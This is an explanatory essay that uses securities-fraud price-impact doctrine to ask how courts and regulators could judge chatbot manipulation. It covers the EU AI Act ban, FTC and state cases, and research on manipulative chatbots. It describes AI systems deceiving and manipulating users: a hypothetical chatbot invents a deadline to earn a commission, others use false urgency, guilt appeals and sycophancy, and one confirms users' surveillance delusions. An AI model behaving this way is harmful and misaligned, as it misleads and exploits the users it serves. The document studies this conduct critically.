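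The trial judge certified the class in August 2024, according to court papers that Zillow Group (2026) filed with its appeal, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2025. The appeals court thought the announcement had revealed new information about the pricing problems and suggested that the company's earlier statements may have obscured them. Zillow asked the Supreme Court to decide how closely the news that lowers a share price must match the earlier statements, arguing that federal appeals courts disagree.

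If courts accept a loose match, they may blame a lie for losses that came from an honest business failure. Closing a division and writing off $300 million, for example, would probably have hurt Zillow's shares even if its executives had been candid all along. If courts insist on a close match, a company can protect itself by keeping its false reassurances vague.

In November 2026, the Fifth Circuit agreed to hear another certification dispute, ExxonMobil's appeal against a class of investors who say the company overvalued oil and gas properties (Corso, 2026, *5th Circ. Agrees To Hear Exxon Investor Cert. Appeal*).

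### Why event studies miss real effects

Much of the evidence about price impact comes from event studies. An economist estimates how a company's shares usually move with the rest of the market and how much they fluctuate on ordinary days. The economist then checks whether the price moved unusually far on the day of the lie or the day the truth came out. By convention, a movement is statistically significant if ordinary fluctuations would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time.

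This standard makes it easy to miss a modest effect. Suppose the pump manufacturer's shares trade at $40, and their daily price changes, apart from general market movements, have a standard deviation of 2 percent. A one-day change must then exceed about 3.9 percent to count as significant. A lie that raises the price by 2 percent in one day adds 80 cents a share, or $8 million across ten million shares, but an event study of that day would miss the increase about five times in six.

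The false report of a large contract raised the stock from $40 to $46, or 15 percent, which would normally be easy to detect. But if it were a meme stock whose price typically fluctuated by 8 percent a day, the threshold would be nearly 16 percent, and the study would miss an effect of this size slightly more than half the time.

Economists can detect smaller effects by combining many similar events, but a lawsuit may involve only one or two useful days. Eugene Fama, the economist who developed the efficient-market theory, wrote that event studies give a clear picture when the event has a precise date and a large effect (quoted in Roper and colleagues). Many alleged lies have neither. The news may leak out gradually, or the company may announce its earnings on the same day. In a price-maintenance case, the lie may not move the price at all.

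Event studies can also find effects that aren't there. About one ordinary day in 20 shows a statistically significant price movement by chance, so an economist who picks days because the price moved can make a market look more responsive than it is. Credit Suisse and the truck maker Nikola accused investors' experts of choosing events subjectively, but the judges certified the classes.

A study that finds no significant price movement does not prove that the lie had no effect. In the Bed Bath & Beyond case, the judge accepted expert testimony that Cohen's tweet had no statistically significant effect on the price, and said this would rebut the presumption even if the presumption applied. That conclusion is sound only if the study would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter, and such effects are hard to detect when a price is swinging wildly. Since *Goldman* puts the burden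 of persuasion on the company, an inconclusive study should not rebut the presumption.

Until September 2026, the Third Circuit went further and treated the lack of a lasting price fall as proof that a misstatement was immaterial. It abandoned that rule in a case about the biotechnology company Ocugen, according to Jones Day's *Third Circuit Abandons Bright-Line Stock-Price Test for Materiality* (2026). Ocugen had announced that it would correct 15 quarters of financial statements. Its shares fell 10.38 percent the next day but recovered within two trading days, so the trial judge dismissed the suit.

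The Third Circuit held that a company's later share price cannot serve as a proxy for materiality. Dechert's *Securities And Derivative Litigation* (2026) points out that companies can still use a small or brief price drop to argue that the lie did not cause investors' losses. Ocugen's quick recovery might mean that traders decided the accounting errors were unimportant, or that unrelated good news had offset them. Finding out which would require checking what else investors learned during those two days.

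## Judging AI manipulation without the user's testimony

Suppose Omar asks a chatbot which travel insurance to buy. The company that runs the chatbot earns a commission on one plan, and the chatbot falsely tells him that this plan's price will rise at midnight. Omar buys it that evening and gives the conversation a thumbs-up. When a company lies to investors, a court can look for the effect in the share price. There is no comparable measure of the chatbot's effect on Omar, so anyone who wants to know whether it manipulated him has to start with the conversation or his own account.

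Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), treats deception as one form of manipulation. A chatbot that made Omar feel guilty about leaving his family unprotected might manipulate him without telling him anything untrue.

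### Two positions on who should judge

One position is that outside assessors can judge a conversation by its likely effect on a reasonable user, much as the FTC judges an advertisement. Omar doesn't know that the deadline is false, so his thumbs-up is weak evidence that the chatbot treated him fairly. An assessor who knows the real price can see the problem. Akbulut and colleagues add that manipulation causes "process harm" even when it fails, because it is an attempt to get around someone's reasoning. On that view, assessors don't need to know whether Omar would have bought the plan anyway.

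The opposing view is that the user's endorsement is essential, because it decides whether the influence was legitimate. People ask chatbots for advice because they want it to affect what they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gives this view some support. It treats values as something each person must discover for themselves, and warns that an AI system that substitutes its own values for the user's may disempower her, however good its intentions. An assessor who overrules a satisfied user could be accused of the same thing.

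Omar approved of the conversation while he still believed in the deadline, so he did not approve of being lied to. The second position is more plausible if endorsement means the approval of a user who knows how the chatbot tried to influence him, but somebody else usually has to discover the attempt before the user can know about it.

The first position also depends somewhat on users, because assessors can't say what would mislead or pressure a reasonable user without knowing what users generally understand, want and object to. But they can learn that from surveys and experiments, without asking Omar.

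### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. According to the German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the ban applies only if four conditions are met:

- Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
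- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior.
- The practice causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely to cause" it.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025, two days after it took effect. They are not binding, but regulators and courts will probably find them persuasive, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*.

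Part of the guidelines resembles a reliance requirement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If regulators had to prove this for each user, they would face the same difficulty as a court trying to work out whether Ruth would have bought the van.

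According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines require only that the effects be "likely" or "capable" of occurring, which regulators assess objectively from the circumstances. The counterfactual question remains, but it is about what the technique would probably do to people. This is close to the first position, and the word "capable" resembles the older American test of a capacity to deceive.

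The Act also covers cases in which a user's testimony would be of little use. Subliminal techniques work beyond a person's consciousness, so a user cannot report them. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, says the relevant harms can accumulate over time. A user may be unable to say which of several hundred conversations changed her. The recital also says the provider need not have intended to cause significant harm.

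The harm must be significant, though the guidelines define harm broadly to include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A false deadline that leads someone to buy an ordinary insurance policy a day early would probably not cause significant harm, although it could break consumer law. The Act does not expressly make a user's approval a defense, but her approval is still relevant to whether the system impaired her decision or harmed her.

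### Chatbots in American consumer cases

The FTC's recent AI cases mostly concern companies' claims about their products rather than the products' output to users. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts three cases about deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading entrepreneurs about earnings, business growth and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

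The FTC's January 2026 suit against JustAnswer involves a chatbot. According to KIOS's *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* (2026), a chatbot called Pearl asks visitors about their problem, then sends them a form to join a question-and-answer service for $1 or $5. The FTC alleges that the company also immediately charges a monthly fee of up to $79, which it discloses only in fine print. JustAnswer replied that it publishes its prices clearly and makes canceling simple.

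The alleged deception is in the form, so the FTC doesn't have to show that Pearl's questions manipulated anyone. Unlike in Omar's case, the victims can find out what happened from their card statements, and the suit says many complained.

In December 2025, the FTC withdrew an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews. The agency had claimed that Rytr gave customers the means to deceive people. According to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*, the agency said that its original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. The FTC is therefore less willing than before to act against a tool just because other people could use it to deceive. The withdrawal does not settle what the FTC would do about a company whose own chatbot misleads its users.

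The FTC has also looked at AI companions, chatbots that simulate personal relationships. Its *Order to File a Special Report*, issued under a resolution of September 2025, requires companies to provide information about their advertising, safety and data handling. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* notes that this is a study, not an enforcement case.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that would apply deception law more directly to what chatbots say. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. The agency asked for public comments on the statement, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). If the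 FTC adopts this approach, it will need to decide what users expect of an answer and whether the steering would matter to them.

Arizona sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the design of its chatbot, ChatGPT. The state alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users, and that this sycophancy keeps them using it (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). A day later, WDBO reported that eight states were suing the company under consumer protection laws (*States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026).

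Arizona's claim about concealment fits traditional deception law fairly well. A court could ask whether ordinary users would want to know that a company had built its chatbot to agree with them, and whether the company's silence would mislead them. It could answer both questions without deciding whether the chatbot manipulated anyone in any particular conversation.

### What users notice

Several recent studies compare what users think of a conversation with what the chatbot was doing. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), some people discussed financial decisions with a neutral chatbot and others with one of two manipulative ones. The neutral chatbot seemed helpful to 97.5 percent of its users, compared with 86.8 and 78.9 percent for the manipulative ones.

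The researchers concluded that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. But a person can notice that an adviser has an agenda and still find the advice useful. In the same financial conversations, 13.2 percent of one manipulative chatbot's users and 28.9 percent of the other's mentioned signs of ulterior motives, compared with none of the neutral chatbot's users. The researchers had not asked about motives, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention. In conversations about emotional problems, fewer users of the manipulative chatbots mentioned such signs (8.1 percent and 9.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the neutral chatbot), and these differences could be due to chance.

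Users seem particularly bad at noticing false statements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments, most of them about political opinions, with 6,923 people. Participants talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated their partner. Whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

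This is strong evidence against using a user's immediate impression to decide whether a chatbot told the truth, but weaker evidence about what users could say later, because the participants gave their ratings right after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Someone who has since checked the facts may answer very differently.

Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or take over decisions that ought to reflect her values. About 0.076 percent of the conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theories about being spied on.

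In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The share was much lower where users had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude had written, which they later regretted.

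Part of that contrast comes from the method. The classifiers often identified actions that conflicted with a user's values by her expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But the higher ratings for distorted beliefs are easy to explain, because someone who still believes that Claude helped her uncover a conspiracy has good reason to be pleased with it.

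Relying on users' approval could also change how chatbots behave, because companies train them on people's preferences. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, this training may produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. They gave Claude a set of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers this way did not change the rate of disempowering ones much, so the preference model neither strongly favored them nor discouraged them.

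### Assessing the conversation itself

The most direct way to borrow from deception law is to assess the message. For Omar's chatbot, assessors would ask what it said about the price, whether that was true, and whether any inaccuracy would matter to someone buying insurance.

Some researchers ask people outside the conversation to judge whether an AI's messages are manipulative. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studied what companion chatbots say when a user tries to leave. Participants imagined using such an app and saw one of six kinds of farewell message, chosen at random. One was an ordinary reply, and the others used tactics such as pressing the user to respond or hinting at what she would miss. Participants then rated how manipulative the message was and whether the company should be legally liable. The method resembles the surveys the FTC uses to find out what an advertisement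 conveys.

It works well for short messages that many people receive. But someone who reads a single farewell from an imaginary companion may react differently from someone who has talked to her own companion every night for a year. The regular user might find the message more painful, or recognize it as a joke she shares with the companion.

Asking a panel of people about every conversation would be too expensive, so laboratories use AI models as judges. Akbulut and colleagues used one to detect eight manipulative tactics, including false promises, appeals to fear and false urgency. They checked it against 5,401 human and expert annotations of 499 chatbot messages. In conversations about public policy, the judge found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of messages when the researchers had told the chatbot to manipulate people, and in 8.8 percent when they had given it a hidden goal but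 not told it to use those tactics.

An AI judge can apply the same standard to thousands of conversations, but that standard may be wrong. DeepMind used its judge only on public policy because that was the subject the researchers had tested it on. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of their classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale from none to severe. But a classifier that always answered "mild" would come that close on every conversation the human did not rate severe. In both studies, the company that made the chatbot also supplied the judge, so a regulator would want independent assessors to repeat the studies.

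The idea of a reasonable user is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to an advertisement. In the DeepMind experiments, people in India generally responded differently from people in Britain and the United States, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. Differences between groups are manageable, since the FTC already judges a targeted advertisement by its effect on the group the seller targeted. But a chatbot can adapt to a single person. If it knows that Omar's father recently died abroad with no insurance, assessors have to ask how a reasonable person in that position would respond to a remark about leaving his family with the bills. They need to know more about Omar for each additional circumstance they take into account.

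### Presuming influence from exposure

Under a rule modeled on the presumption of reliance in consumer cases, a court might presume that a false statement influenced a user if it appeared in the user's conversation, would have mattered to a reasonable person, and came before the user made the choice it favored. Omar's case meets all three requirements, so the company would have to show that the deadline made no difference to him.

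One objection is that chatbots have no equivalent of the freezer salesmen's memorized script in *Vasquez*, because they write a new answer for every user. A company's standing instructions to its chatbot are something like a script, and a lawyer might argue that everyone who used a chatbot with manipulative instructions was exposed to manipulation. But an instruction alone is poor evidence of what any one user read. Even when the DeepMind researchers told a chatbot to manipulate people, their judge found no manipulative tactic in about 70 percent of its messages.

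Conversation logs solve much of this problem. The court in *Vasquez* had to infer what each salesman told each customer, but a company can search its logs for every user whom its chatbot told about a midnight deadline. A class could then be limited to those users.

It is harder to know whether the false statement changed anyone's mind. A buyer of Figgie's heat detectors heard a sales talk built around a few safety claims. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Persuasion depended heavily on the number of claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with it. If one of the 37 claims was false, a user who changed her mind may well have done so because of the other 36. The presumption of reliance is more reasonable when the false claim was central to the decision, or when much of what the chatbot said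 was false.

Materiality fits tactics that involve no false claim even less well, because it concerns information and a guilt trip may contain none. A court could instead ask whether the tactic would likely sway a reasonable user, but the DeepMind results suggest that manipulative-looking tactics do not reliably work. In the public policy experiments, the chatbot that researchers told to manipulate people used such tactics more than three times as often as the one with only a hidden goal, but it was not significantly better at changing people's opinions or getting them to act.

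Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behavior, although blaming other groups correlated with more change in beliefs. These correlations don't establish cause, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Explicit instructions to manipulate also made the chatbot more effective on some measures in conversations about finance and health. The results are therefore a reason not to presume that manipulation succeeded, though they don't show that it is harmless.

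### Sixty extra choices

A third method is to measure the effect on a group, which takes the place of price impact in investors' cases. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 1,000 people to two groups of 500. One group sees the chatbot with the false midnight deadline, and the other sees the same chatbot without it. In the first group, 34 percent (170 people) choose the plan, compared with 22 percent (110 people) in the second. The manipulative version therefore produces a net 60 extra choices, and no one has to explain their choice. Allowing for chance, the true effect on a group this size is probably between about 32 and 88 extra choices.

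As in the dark-pattern experiments, no one can tell whose choices the deadline changed. If it put nobody off, 60 of the 170 buyers chose the plan because of the deadline, and the other 110 would have chosen it anyway. A presumption that every buyer chose the plan because of the deadline would then be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them.

It may also have put off some people who would otherwise have bought the plan. If it won over 80 people and put off 20, the net figure would still be 60. Based on the experiment alone, it could have won over anywhere from 60 people to all 170.

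A regulator can still use those 60 choices to work out what the company gained. If the plan costs $50, the deadline brought in $3,000 from this group. The regulator could take that sum from the company without identifying anyone who was swayed. If 100,000 customers had seen the same deadline and responded in the same way, it would have produced 12,000 extra sales.

But the experiment measures influence, which is not always illegitimate. Suppose the chatbot had instead truthfully pointed out that the plan covers hospital bills abroad, and this had produced the same rise in sales, from 22 to 34 percent. The chatbot would then have influenced people by giving them a good reason to buy.

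The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a real example of the same problem. People who had talked to an AI system gave an average of 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The researchers had told the AI system to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. To decide whether it was more manipulative than the fundraisers, assessors would have to look at whether the facts were true and how the system used them, since its larger effect doesn't establish that.

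The meaning of the measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. In the donation experiment, the control group had an unrelated conversation with a chatbot, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole persuasive conversation, including its good arguments. The DeepMind control group read cards that favored one side, so that comparison measures what a chatbot added to one-sided reading. For a legal case, the control should usually be the same conversation without the disputed tactic. If the manipulative chatbot made a generally good case for the insurance plan, comparing it with no conversation would count sales produced by that case as effects of the deadline.

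Suppose a third group of 500 talks to a chatbot that recommends the plan honestly, and 30 percent choose it. If the proper comparison is with this group, the deadline added only 20 choices. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the experimenter would need more than 2,000 people in each group to be likely to detect it. Being able to recruit more people is still an advantage over an event study, where the researcher cannot add more days on which a company told the same lie.

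The timing of the measurement matters too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' average effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. A same-day measurement may therefore greatly overstate the lasting effect if the complaint is that a chatbot changed people's beliefs. But the same-day effect is the relevant one if the chatbot sold Omar a nonrefundable plan, because he can't get his money back when the effect fades.

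### What logs leave out

Complete logs are the biggest advantage a court would have over courts in earlier cases. A smoker may not remember which advertisement persuaded him 40 years ago, but a chatbot company may have every word its chatbot sent a user. Logs can also show what the user believed before the conversation, if he said so, and how his questions changed.

Transcripts show much less about what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018 percent. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people can regret taking a chatbot's advice without returning to the chat to say so. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed any influence that built up over several.

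An excerpt can also mislead if it leaves out how the conversation began. In a suit against the companion company Character.AI, Kentucky's attorney general has quoted chatbots that allegedly told users to starve or cut themselves. *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, notes that the circumstances of these conversations are not clear. Some of the replies would be alarming in almost any context, particularly if a child received them. But to judge what they show about the product, a court would want to know who was typing, what that person had asked for and what instructions the chatbot had.

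Companies hold most of the conversation logs, and users have a strong interest in keeping them private. The Claude study used a tool that gave the researchers summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. These summaries are enough to estimate how common a pattern is, but a court deciding whether a chatbot manipulated a particular user would need to read what it said to her.

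### Context that only the user knows

Even a complete log can be ambiguous. Suppose Priya asks a chatbot to shame her into going running, because gentle reminders have never worked. For the next month, it tells her that she is lazy and is letting herself down. An assessor who sees only those messages will find repeated appeals to guilt. But Priya asked for them, and she can tell the chatbot to stop. The assessor may not know this if she made the request in an earlier conversation or chose a setting labeled "tough coach".

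The Claude study had a milder version of this problem. One of its classifiers, meant to detect users who treated the chatbot as an authority over them, picked up creative role-play and some conversations in which the user gave the orders. Sustained role-play could still affect someone, but an assessor who takes every line literally will misunderstand it.

The same applies to decisions that depend on the user's values. A user who asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship, then sends it unchanged, may have made up her mind weeks ago and wanted help with the wording because she was writing in her second language. In the log, it would still look as though she let Claude decide. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts usually don't reveal a person's authentic values, so they mainly report the *potential* for distortion rather than how often it occurred.

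This is the best argument for the second position, but it applies more strongly to some kinds of influence than to others. The midnight deadline was false whatever Omar's values were, so assessors can conclude that the chatbot misled him without asking whether he minded or would have bought the plan anyway. They need the user's perspective much more when judging whether pressure was welcome or whether a decision was really the user's own.

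### When testimony still helps

Priya's request shows that approval given in advance can be better evidence than approval given afterward. She knew what the chatbot would do and why, and it had not yet had a chance to influence her. But if the chatbot began using guilt to sell her running shoes, she could reasonably say she had never agreed to that.

Approval given afterward is more useful if the user knows what happened. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate informed approval from uninformed approval. Participants talk to a manipulative chatbot for 7 to 10 turns, some with on-screen labels that point out its tactics. They rate its advice, learn about its hidden incentive, and then rate the advice again. If Omar found out that the deadline was false and that the company earned a commission, and still said he was glad to have the plan, that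 would be a good reason to think the lie did him little harm.

If Omar were content with his choice, that would not be a good reason to let the chatbot go on telling other people about the deadline. Nor would it show that the lie had no effect on him, since people can be content with a choice they would not otherwise have made. Some users also keep a false belief whatever they learn. Most of the Claude users who had apparently acted on distorted beliefs went on expressing them.

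Learning about a hidden incentive can also make people too critical. A user who hears about a commission may decide that good advice was worthless. Researchers could check for this by telling some users of an honest chatbot that it had a hidden incentive and measuring how far its ratings fall. They would have to correct the false information afterward.

Testimony also helps show whether people can protect themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tests a tool that warns users about manipulative tactics in conversations. It records whether people notice a suspicious message and, separately, whether they follow the message's recommendation. If people notice a tactic and follow the recommendation anyway, a warning label will not protect them, and the company would have to stop using the tactic.

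Users are often the only people who can say what happened after the conversation. If Omar canceled the plan the next morning and got his money back, he lost very little. If he turned down a cheaper plan from his employer because of the deadline, he lost the difference in price. Neither fact would appear in the chatbot's logs, and he can report either one without guessing what he would have done if the chatbot had told him the truth.
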